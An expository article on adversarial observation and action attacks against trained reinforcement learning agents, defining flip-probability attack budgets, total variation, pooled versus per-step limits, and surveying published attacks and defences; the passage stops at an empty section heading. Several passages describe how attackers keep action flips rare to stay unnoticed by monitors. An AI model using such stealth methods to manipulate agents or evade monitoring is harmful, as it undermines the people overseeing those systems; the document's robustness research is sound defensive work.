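# Attack budgets stated as action-flip probabilities in reinforcement learning: state-neutral and targeted adversaries

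## Background: trained policies, altered observations and the attacker's limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Trained agents play video games, control simulated robots and, in some applications, steer vehicles. The agent chooses its actions based on what it observes, such as a camera image, a set of joint angles or a position from a satellite receiver. Someone who can alter those observations can therefore make it act differently without altering the agent or its surroundings.

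Researchers usually limit how far this attacker can move an observation from its true value. They can also let the attacker alter observations freely as long as the probability of changing the agent's action stays below a set threshold. How much reward the attacker can destroy within such a limit depends on the attacker's goal, particularly whether it seeks any change of action or only a harmful or chosen one.

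### Decision processes, policies and action values

The standard model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$ over an episode. Discounting makes later rewards count for less.

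In a simple example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff towards a hut. The state is the square it stands on. It can step forward along the path, left (inland) or right (over the edge). Reaching the hut earns a reward of 1 and falling earns −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other step earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent three steps from the hut that walks straight there gets a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, because the reward comes on the third step and is discounted twice.

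An agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that it takes action $a$ when it observes $s$. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest score, so that action has probability 1. A sampled policy draws its action at random, with probabilities such as 0.95 for forward, 0.04 for left and 0.01 for right. The difference matters for counting action flips, because a sampled policy can act differently on two visits to the same square with no attacker present.

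The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the usual recursive form:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Suppose the cliff walker has a greedy policy that goes forward on the path and, from any inland square, steps right to return to it. Three steps from the hut, going forward is worth 0.81. Stepping left adds two steps and is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Stepping right is worth −1. A flip from forward to left therefore reduces the value by about 0.15, and a flip from forward to right reduces it by 1.81, roughly twelve times as much.

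### Acting on a false observation

Huang and colleagues introduced attacks on the observations of trained agents in 2017. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, then gave the problem a widely used formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends the ordinary process with an adversary $\nu$, which maps each true state to a perturbed observation, and a set $B(s)$ of the observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. At each step the adversary sees $s$ and shows the agent $\nu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. The environment then determines the reward and the next state from that action and the true state $s$.

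In the cliff example, an attacker can make the agent fall with a single false observation. While the agent is on the path, the attacker shows it the square one step inland. The policy's action for that square is to step right, back to the path, so the agent steps right from its actual position and falls off the cliff.

For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value of a state under attack satisfies

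$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi,\nu}(s') \Big).$$

The false observation enters this equation only through the policy, and everything else depends on the true state. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) concludes that such an attack can lower the return only by leading the agent to act badly, since the dynamics and the rewards stay as they were. For a policy without memory, then, an altered observation that leaves the action probabilities unchanged causes no loss, however strange it looks. This is the basic reason why the action flip is a sensible unit for measuring an attack.

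In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the best policy without an attacker picks the rewarded action everywhere and, with $\gamma = 0.99$, has a value of 100 from every state. The attacker swaps the observations so that every action is wrong, and the value drops to 0. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state has a value of only 50, but keeps it under attack because false observations don't change its action probabilities. Some greedy policy is always at least as good as any sampled one when there is no attacker, but the example proves that this can fail under attack. It also proves that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state against the strongest attacker.

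The agent is like a robot with a faulty sensor. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that once the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable decision process, the standard model for noisy or incomplete observation. A real attacker is worse than noise because it can study the policy first and choose a rule to exploit it.

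### The attacker's own decision process

Against a fixed policy, the attacker also has a sequential decision problem, and it has the same mathematical form as the agent's. The attacker's state is the true state $s$, and the attacker's action is the choice of a perturbed observation $\tilde s$. Sun and Zheng write the transition function and the reward of an attacker who wants to minimise the agent's return as

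$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,\tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \tilde R(s,\tilde s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, R(s,a).$$

The policy is now part of the environment, where it determines the probability of each action given the observation the attacker chooses. This requires a fixed policy that responds only to the current observation. If the agent kept learning or remembered earlier observations, the attacker's state would have to include what the agent retained.

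Suppose the agent is again on the path, three steps from the hut. An attacker who always shows the truth receives −0.81. Showing the inland square at once yields 1, and waiting one step before doing so yields 0.9, so the attacker lies immediately. A good attack can also include steps on which the attacker changes nothing. If the agent starts one square inland, no single step can take it over the edge, so the best attack is to show the truth, let the agent walk back to the path, and lie on the following step.

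McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result. Their attacker may alter the state, the observation, the action or the reward, and has a reward function $g(s,a,r)$ that need not be the negative of the agent's. Setting $g = -r$ models an attacker who wants to minimise the agent's reward. Setting $g = 1$ when the agent's action matches a chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$, and 0 otherwise, models an attacker who wants the agent to follow that policy. In both cases the attacker can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem if the rewards take finitely many values. But when the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

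Even when an attack can be computed in polynomial time, the computation may be impractical, because the attacker has as many actions as there are admissible observations, and with camera images that number is enormous. In many published attacks, the attacker therefore considers only the current step and chooses the observation that leads to the worst immediate action by some measure. Belaire and colleagues call such attackers myopic and distinguish them from attackers who plan over more of the episode.

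### Distance budgets and what the attacker knows

If $B(s)$ contained every state, the attacker could show the same picture all day and the agent would learn nothing from its observations. The usual restriction is a distance budget $\varepsilon$. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) gives the conventional definition, a ball around the true observation:

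$$B_p^\varepsilon(s) = \{\tilde s : \|\tilde s - s\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the typical choice according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every coordinate may change at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. In an image, for example, the brightness of every pixel can shift slightly. The $\ell_2$ norm, which *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large shift in one coordinate leaves less room to change the others.

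Distance is easy to compute and needs no knowledge of the policy, but it is a poor guide to an attack's effect. Belaire and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on undefended agents trained by PPO, a common learning algorithm. The average score fell by 97% in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot (from 4,128 to 128), and by 30% in a highway-merging task (from 14.94 to 10.42). Part of the gap must come from the tasks themselves, since their observations have different scales and mistakes do different amounts of harm, so it is hard to judge the effect of a budget of 0.1 without running the attack. The abstract of *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* raises a different problem, arguing that norm-limited attacks can barely alter what an image depicts, even with a fairly large budget, and that some defences look strong for this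 reason.

Access also affects what an attacker can achieve within a budget. A white-box attacker has the policy network and can compute how each small change to an observation would shift the action probabilities. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, takes a single step that moves every coordinate of the observation by a fixed amount in whichever direction most increases the attacker's objective. A black-box attacker lacks the network and must work from the agent's visible behaviour, or build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can still learn an optimal attack by interacting with both.

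Access to the policy matters more when the attack budget is a probability than when it is a distance. An attacker can check a distance using only the true and false observations, but needs the policy's action probabilities to work out how likely the false observation is to change the action. A white-box attacker can get these probabilities directly from the policy, while a black-box attacker must estimate them from repeated trials.

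### Why limit the probability of a flip

A flip-probability budget, written $\beta$, limits the probability that an attack changes the agent's action, whereas a distance budget limits only how far the attack changes the observation. A flip-probability budget suits settings where the people monitoring a running agent can check its actions but have no clean copy of its observations, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must keep action changes rare. It also means the same thing whether the observations are pixels or joint angles.

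*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* sets a similar limit for stealthy attacks. Besides staying within a norm ball, a stealthy attack must not reduce the agent's task reward, because the agent might easily notice a dramatic drop. Zhang and colleagues' model also allows such limits, since $B(s)$ can be any set of states, and a per-step cap on flips is another way to choose that set.

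Action flips that are rare can still do serious harm. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. In open country an attacker can wipe out nearly all the information in an observation and the agent will recover, while the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. They raise this against attacks of fixed strength, but it applies equally to a fixed flip probability, because one wrong step in a hundred matters much less in open country than on the bridge. Belaire and colleagues point out a similar gap in defences that train the policy to act alike on similar observations. These defences make an attack less likely to succeed but do little to reduce the harm if it does.

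### State-neutral, untargeted and targeted

Most papers divide attacks into untargeted and targeted, but they define these terms differently. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, call an attack "untargeted" if it only has to change the action, and "targeted" if it makes the agent act as an opponent's policy dictates. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also calls its attacks untargeted, but they aim to minimise the agent's cumulative reward, so the attacker cares which action the agent takes.

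"Targeted" also has several meanings. The target may be a single action, such as a step to the right at this moment. It may be a behaviour, such as keeping well inland for the whole walk, and McMahan and colleagues' policy $\pi^\dagger$ is a target of this kind. It may also be a state, as in an earlier attack by Lin and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe as luring the agent to a designated state.

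Under a distance budget this looseness matters little, because every attacker chooses from the same ball whatever the objective. Under a flip-probability budget it hides the main question, which is whether the attacker distinguishes between flips of equal probability. Such flips use equal amounts of budget, but on the cliff path the agent loses 0.15 from one flip and 1.81 from another. A state-neutral adversary is an attacker whose objective counts only whether, or how much, the action changes, with no preference among states or replacement actions. A targeted adversary is one whose objective ranks the replacement actions, either by a behaviour or outcome the attacker wants or by the harm they do. By these definitions the reward-minimising attacker is targeted, though much of the literature classifies it otherwise.

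The label "state-neutral" is uncommon, and searches of preprints and the wider web found no attack paper that uses it. The idea itself is familiar. Belaire and colleagues, for instance, base their defence on the assumption that an adversary generally looks for the attack that changes the victim's behaviour most, which is a state-neutral objective. The word "neutral" can also mislead, since *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it for a harmless participant whom the agent must tell apart from an adversary. A state-neutral adversary can cause harm. For example, the cliff walker goes over the edge if the observation most likely to change its action makes it step right.

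## Formal models: ways to write a budget as a probability

Papers on attacks use the word "budget" for several quantities. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), the attack budget is the distance budget $\varepsilon$. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which studies attackers who falsify rewards, has a budget $B$ and lists the fraction of steps attacked, 0.4, as a separate setting.

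An attack can involve chance in three ways. The attacker may take over the agent's action with some probability, tamper with an observation with some probability, or pick at random which false observation to show. The formulas look alike, but each probability refers to a different event, and only a limit on changes to the agent's action is a flip-probability budget.

### Replacing the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study an adversary who overrides the agent's action and leaves its observation alone. At each step a weighted coin decides who acts. The environment executes the agent's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$, so the overall behaviour is

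$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi'$ is the adversary's policy. They call this a probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process, and compare the adversary's intervention to someone suddenly pushing a robot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the agent's value against the worst such adversary as

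$$V(s) = (1-\alpha) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ also takes later attacks into account.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the cliff walker heads straight for the hut. One step away, the walker's value is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.8$, because the adversary's worst action is always the step over the edge. Two steps away, the value is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \approx 0.55$, where one factor of 0.9 is the chance that the walker keeps control and the other is the discount. Three steps away, it is about 0.34, compared with 0.81 without an adversary.

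Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal in this model, but in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, tossing a coin beat every greedy policy. The results differ because the agent's policy restricts only an attacker who changes observations. That attacker can only cause actions that the policy takes on some observation, and a random policy makes it harder to force a bad one. An adversary who replaces actions gets the worst action in a share $\alpha$ of cases whatever the agent does, so the agent may as well choose the best action in the rest.

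They also prove that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first, and that the problem is a special case of the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent prepares for the worst environment in a given set. Here the set contains every environment the adversary could imitate by intervening. To find the optimal policy, their algorithm alternates between computing the agent's best reply to the current adversary and moving the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its worst one-step choice. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$.

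In a second model from the same paper, the environment executes the weighted sum $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha a'$ of the two actions at every step, so $\alpha$ is no longer a probability. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot. The best policy may now have to be random. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) trains a set of drone-navigation policies at several values of $\alpha$ with this kind of weighting, so its $\alpha$ is not a flip probability either.

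Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots against a learned adversary, with $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best on Hopper, and they used 0.1 for the other tasks. In most tasks, the policies did better than those from ordinary training, even without any disturbance. They discuss one exception, the inverted pendulum, where the agent balances a pole. Training with action replacement did worse there, and they suggest that too strong an adversary prevents the agent from solving the task at all. In theory, giving the adversary more training updates than the agent should have made no difference, but performance fell when they did this.

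The tests varied the robot's mass and replaced some actions with random noise. They measured how well preparation for one disturbance carries over to others, but not how much an adversary with a given $\alpha$ could reduce the reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues treat the harder case where the agent must learn the environment from experience. Their algorithm, ARRLC, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action value. The agent follows the optimistic estimates, while a simulated adversary uses the pessimistic ones to find the most harmful action. The gap between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy is from the best one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total shortfall grows as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for large $K$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate even without an adversary, so preparing for action replacement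 requires hardly any more experience in the worst case.

The test of ARRLC used a standard cliff-walking task, a grid of 4 by 12 squares where each move gives a reward of -1 and a fall gives -100. After training with a replacement probability of 0.2, actions were replaced at various rates, either with random actions or with a step towards the cliff. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a comparable algorithm without the simulated adversary. The fixed step towards the cliff is effectively a targeted attack because, unlike random replacement, it favors a particular action.

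### Partial control of another agent

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to a second agent that shares the victim's environment. At each step, the attacker controls this agent with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, called the attack budget, and otherwise the agent behaves normally. This models cases such as a hijacking in which the attacker meets resistance.

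This is the closest published term to a budget in units of action probability, but the changed actions are the opponent's. The victim sees the true state and follows its own policy, and it loses because the opponent's behaviour leads it into situations it handles badly. The paper bounds the victim's lost value and the shift in the states it visits, and both bounds are proportional to $\epsilon_\pi$.

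The experiments use RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between legged robots. The table gives the attacker's score against an undefended victim and against victims trained for a particular budget. The victim's score is its win rate plus half its tie rate, and the attacker's is presumably calculated the same way.

| Victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
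| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained for 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Trained for 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Trained for 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In every row, the score rises with the attacker's control. The table has no column for a budget of zero, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.59 comes from the attack. The best defence at each budget is the victim trained for that budget, but training for too weak an attacker does more harm than training for too strong an attacker. A victim trained for full control does only slightly worse than the best defence against weaker attackers (0.44 compared with 0.38 at a budget of 0.3), whereas a victim trained for 0.3 allows an attacker with full control to score 0.71.

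The budget also affects how visible the attack is. In a comparison of attackers with the same winning rate, one with $\epsilon_\pi = 0.2$ changed the distribution of states much less than one with full control.

### Attacking some of the observations

An attacker who tampers with observations may do so only part of the time. If each observation comes under attack independently with probability $p$, and the attacker then shows $\nu(s)$, the agent behaves according to

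$$(1-p)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s) + p\,\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)).$$

The formula is the same as for action replacement, except that the second term must be what the agent's own policy does on a false observation. If the cliff walker's policy never steps right on any observation, an attacker who falsifies observations cannot push it over the edge, though an attacker who replaces actions still can.

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, use a more general model of timing, a Markov chain that switches between calm and attack. After a calm step, the next step is calm with probability $m$. After an attacked step, the next is calm with probability $n$. In the long run the attacked share of steps is

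$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1-m}{1-m+n}.$$

Independent attacks with probability $p$ are the special case $m = n = 1-p$.

Attacks that cover the same share of steps can differ greatly in how long each burst lasts. With $m = n = 0.5$, half of all steps are attacked, in bursts that average two steps. With $m = 0.995$ and $n = 0.005$, the share is still one half, but bursts average 200 steps. Havens and colleagues report that an ordinary PPO agent trained under attack earned a normalised return during training of 0.75 with the short bursts and 0.24 with the long ones, compared with 0.96 without attacks. They suggest that fast switching lets a single policy treat attacked and unattacked steps as one mixed situation, while long bursts keep pulling the policy away from what it has learned.

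A fixed policy doesn't learn, so it would not be harmed in that way. The attacks were also random noise or a constant bias within a distance limit, not perturbations optimised against the policy. The experimenters switched them on and off on a schedule, such as 5,000 steps on and 10,000 off. The values of $m$ and $n$ presumably describe how often the schedule switched. Even so, a frequency alone does not fully describe an attack.

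### A limit on the flip itself

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the usual distance-limited attack, in which the attacker looks for the observation within the distance budget that changes the policy's output most. A flip-probability budget makes the change in output a constraint rather than the objective, and the attacker may show a random mixture of observations.

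Let $\nu(\tilde s \mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker shows $\tilde s$ when the true state is $s$. This is a channel in the communications sense, a rule that turns an input into a random output. For a greedy policy with best action $a^*(s)$, the limit is

$$\sum_{\tilde s} \nu(\tilde s \mid s)\, \mathbf{1}[a^*(\tilde s) \neq a^*(s)] \le \beta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the best action has changed and 0 otherwise. All the randomness comes from the attacker. Any single observation either changes the greedy action or doesn't, so an attacker with $\beta = 0.05$ has to randomise in order to use the budget at all. On the cliff path, such an attacker could show the inland square one time in twenty and the truth otherwise.

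With a sampled policy the agent's own draw is random as well. Averaging over the channel gives the action probabilities under attack, $\pi_\nu(a \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde s} \nu(\tilde s \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \tilde s)$. The limit then applies to the total variation distance between these and the normal probabilities:

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\nu(a \mid s)\big| \le \beta.$$

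For a greedy policy this reduces to the indicator formula, so a single definition covers both cases.

### Why total variation is a flip probability

Total variation distance, which is half a sum of absolute differences, is also a probability, though this may not be obvious. Suppose the cliff walker goes forward, left or right with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 normally, and 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 under attack. The total variation distance is 0.05.

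An action flip occurs when the action an agent takes under attack differs from the one it would have taken otherwise. Only one of these actions ever happens, so the probability of a flip depends on how the two random draws are paired. Suppose the agent normally chooses "forward" 95% of the time, "left" 4% and "right" 1%, and the attack changes these probabilities to 90%, 4% and 6%. Both draws can be "forward" at most 90% of the time, both "left" at most 4% and both "right" at most 1%, because neither draw may exceed its own probabilities. They can therefore agree at most 95% of the time. In the remaining 5% of cases, the normal draw is "forward" and the attacked draw is "right". For any two distributions, the smallest probability of disagreement that a pairing can achieve is their total variation distance.

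Two independent draws give a misleading answer. With no attack at all, two draws from the normal policy differ with probability

$$1 - (0.95^2 + 0.04^2 + 0.01^2) \approx 0.096.$$

If an experimenter ran the policy twice on the same true state and counted how often the two actions differed, they would record a flip rate of nearly 10% even if the attacker did nothing. For an agent that chooses evenly among three actions, this false flip rate would be 67%.

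Reusing the same random number for both draws removes the false flips but can still overstate the effect of an attack. Suppose the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals for forward, left and right, in that order, and picks the action whose interval contains the random number. The extra probability of going right shifts the interval for left, so some numbers that selected "left" now select "right", and some that selected "forward" now select "left". The two draws disagree 9% of the time instead of 5%. Using the action probabilities to compute the distance is safer whenever they are available.

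It also matters whether one averages over false observations before or after measuring the distance. For example, an agent might go forward or left with equal probability on the true state, always forward on observation A, and always left on observation B. If an attacker shows A and B equally often, the overall action probabilities don't change, so averaging first gives a distance of zero. Measuring the distance for each observation and then averaging gives 0.5. The first distance is the relevant one for reward if the policy has no memory, while the second is more informative to someone who can see which observation the attacker showed.

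### Attack probability and realised flip rate

An attack with probability $\alpha$ or $p$ usually changes the action less often than that. When an adversary replaces actions, the probability of a flip is

$$D_{TV}(\pi, \pi_\alpha) = \alpha\, D_{TV}(\pi, \pi'),$$

and with partial attacks on observations it is $p\, D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\big)$. In both cases the second factor is at most 1. An attacker who tampers with 20% of observations and changes a greedy action in 60% of those attempts has a flip rate of 12%. An adversary who takes over the action and then chooses what the agent would have done anyway has a flip rate of zero.

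Liu, Liu and colleagues note that replacement with probability $\rho$, their symbol for $\alpha$, always stays within a total variation distance of $\rho$ from the original policy. For greedy policies, any behaviour within that distance is also a replacement attack, but for sampled policies it may not be. If the walker goes forward with probability 0.95, an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ can lower that probability only to $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, while a total variation limit of 0.1 lets it fall to 0.85. The gap grows as the policy becomes more random. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, each action keeps a probability of at least 0.45 under replacement, compared with 0.40 under the total variation limit.

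Measuring the realised flip rate over an episode requires comparing the agent's action at each step with the action its policy would choose in the current true state, however the agent reached that state. A step-by-step comparison with a separate, clean episode would also count later differences that the attacker did not directly cause, because one changed action usually leads the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached.

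### Per-step and pooled budgets

A per-step budget limits the flip probability in every state. Write $f(s)$ for that probability. A pooled budget limits only its average over the episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f(s_t)\Big] \le \beta,$$

where the states are the ones the agent visits under attack. Any attack that respects a per-step budget also respects the pooled budget with the same $\beta$, but not the other way round. In an episode of 100 steps with $\beta = 0.05$, a pooled budget allows the attacker to do nothing on 95 steps and change the action with certainty on the other five. Under a per-step budget the attacker can never be sure of changing the action at a given moment. Over time flips become likely all the same, since a per-step probability of 0.01 yields at least one flip in 100 steps about 63% of the time if the draws are independent.

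A pooled budget that limits the expected number of flips lets an attacker leave most episodes alone and concentrate on a few, while a hard cap applies to each episode separately. Limiting the total number of flips also differs from limiting the average fraction of actions flipped when an attack can end the episode. If a flip makes the cliff walker fall on its first step, the attacker has changed only one action in total, but 100% of the actions in that episode.

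The form of the budget affects how one computes the best attack. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) limits the discounted average, over the whole run, of a measure of how detectable the altered transitions are. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the attacker maximises one long-run total while keeping another below a limit. An optimal attack can then depend on the current state alone, but it generally has to be random. The same method works for flips if the flip probability replaces the detectability measure. With a hard cap on the number of flips, the attacker must also track how many remain, because an attack that is worthwhile with three flips left may be wasteful with one.

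Attackers with a pooled distance budget have the same incentive to save. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), the attacker plans a sequence of changes to the agent's actions and divides one size limit among them. The attack in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) changes the observation only if it can induce an action whose value is lower than the best action's by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the true observation and saves the whole budget.

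*ACReL* (2021) describes episodes in a grid world with lava, where the adversary shifts the probabilities of moving in each direction. In one episode, the adversary uses its whole budget at the start and pushes the agent into the lava. In another, it uses its whole budget, fails, and has no further influence. In a third, it saves some of its budget until the agent has to pass close to the lava, then uses the rest to move the agent right next to the edge.

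### Continuous actions

Robots often have actions, such as torques, that can take any value in a range. With a deterministic policy, nearly every change in the observation changes the action slightly. Under the literal definition of a flip, almost any false observation therefore causes one with certainty, even if it changes a torque only in the sixth decimal place.

One remedy is to count a flip only if the action changes by more than some tolerance $\delta$. The budget then limits the probability that $\|\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\| > \delta$, where $\mu(s)$ is the action for observation $s$ and $\tilde s$ is the perturbed observation. This probability is easy to measure, but choosing $\delta$ requires knowledge of the task, such as the smallest change in torque that affects the robot's movement.

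Many continuous policies also add random noise, which brings total variation back into play. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and an attack moves the mean by a distance $d$, then

$$D_{TV} = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \approx \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \quad \text{for small } d/\sigma,$$

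where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\pi$ under the root is the number. Zhang and colleagues give an approximation that is twice as large, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; d/\sigma$. Under the half-sum definition, which they also use, the smaller constant is the correct one.

The flip probability depends heavily on the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a flip probability of about 8%. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the same shift gives about 68%. Developers often add noise during training to help an agent explore, then switch it off in use, where any nonzero shift gives a flip probability of 1. For continuous actions, a value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the noise level or the tolerance.

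### Limits on the distribution of false observations

Some attackers are subject to a probabilistic limit that concerns the false observations themselves. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a prior distribution $p_0(\tilde s \mid s)$, which describes the noise one would expect in the environment, such as the normal error of a sensor. The attacker may depart from it at a price:

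$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s \sim \nu}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)} \big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] + \lambda\, D_f\big(\nu(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence, one of a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for departing from the prior. With the KL divergence, the best attack multiplies the prior probability of each observation by $\exp(-\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi]/\lambda)$ and normalizes. Observations that lead to low-value actions become more likely, and in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the attacker always shows the worst one.

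The penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't correspond to any fixed flip probability. Suppose that on the cliff path, three steps from the hut, ordinary sensor error shows the agent the inland square 5% of the time. The agent's action is worth −1 if it sees the inland square and 0.81 if it sees its true position. With $\lambda = 1$ the attacker shows the inland square 24% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, 66% of the time. Where the two actions differ little in value, the same $\lambda$ would hardly move the attacker from the prior. In this respect the penalty resembles a pooled budget more than a per-step one.

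Their Epsilon Worst-Case attack is simpler. With probability $\kappa$, the attacker shows the agent the observation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one that leads to the lowest action value. Otherwise it draws an observation uniformly from the same ball. The flip probability can differ from $\kappa$, because the uniform draws can change the action and the worst observation may not. If the worst observation and a tenth of the ball flip a greedy action, then $\kappa = 0.3$ gives a flip probability of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$. If no observation in the ball changes the action, the flip probability is zero for every $\kappa$. Both attackers are targeted, since they rank actions by value.

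Nakanishi and colleagues used these attackers in both training and testing on four simulated robots. For the Epsilon Worst-Case version, they raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.8 or 1 during training. In the two more complex tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained only to act similarly on similar observations when attacks were strong. They did slightly worse on Walker2d, where the perturbations were smaller.

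Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an attacker who makes the agent train in a false environment. The true transition function $X$ comes from a known set of possibilities. The attacker replaces it with a false one, $Y$, drawn once with probability $P(Y \mid X)$ and kept throughout training. The budget $B$ limits the expected cost of the replacement, $\mathbb{E}[C(X \to Y)]$. Within this budget, the attacker minimises the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which measures how much the agent can learn about the true environment from the false one. This is the problem of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how little information a signal can carry at a given level of error.

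The attacker has to choose at random, because an agent that knew the attacker always swapped the same two environments could swap them back. If the choice is random, the agent may not be able to tell which environment is real, even if it knows the attacker's exact probabilities. The attacker can get the same effect without altering the environment by choosing a random relabelling of the states before training and applying it to every observation.

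In their numerical example there are two equally likely environments. Making the agent see the second when the first is real costs 1.5, and the reverse costs 2. With probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for these two confusions, the budget is

$$0.5 \times 1.5\, p_1 + 0.5 \times 2\, p_2 \le B.$$

The agent's loss rises with $B$ and levels off at about 44.3% of the value without an attack when $B$ reaches 0.711. An attacker who always showed the second environment would leave the agent with no information, but this would take a budget of 0.75. The loss levels off before that because, once the evidence is too weak to change which policy looks best, the agent follows the same compromise policy whatever it observes. Confusing the agent further uses more of the budget without increasing the loss.

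## Theorems: what a flip-probability limit implies about distance and lost reward

### From flips to lost reward

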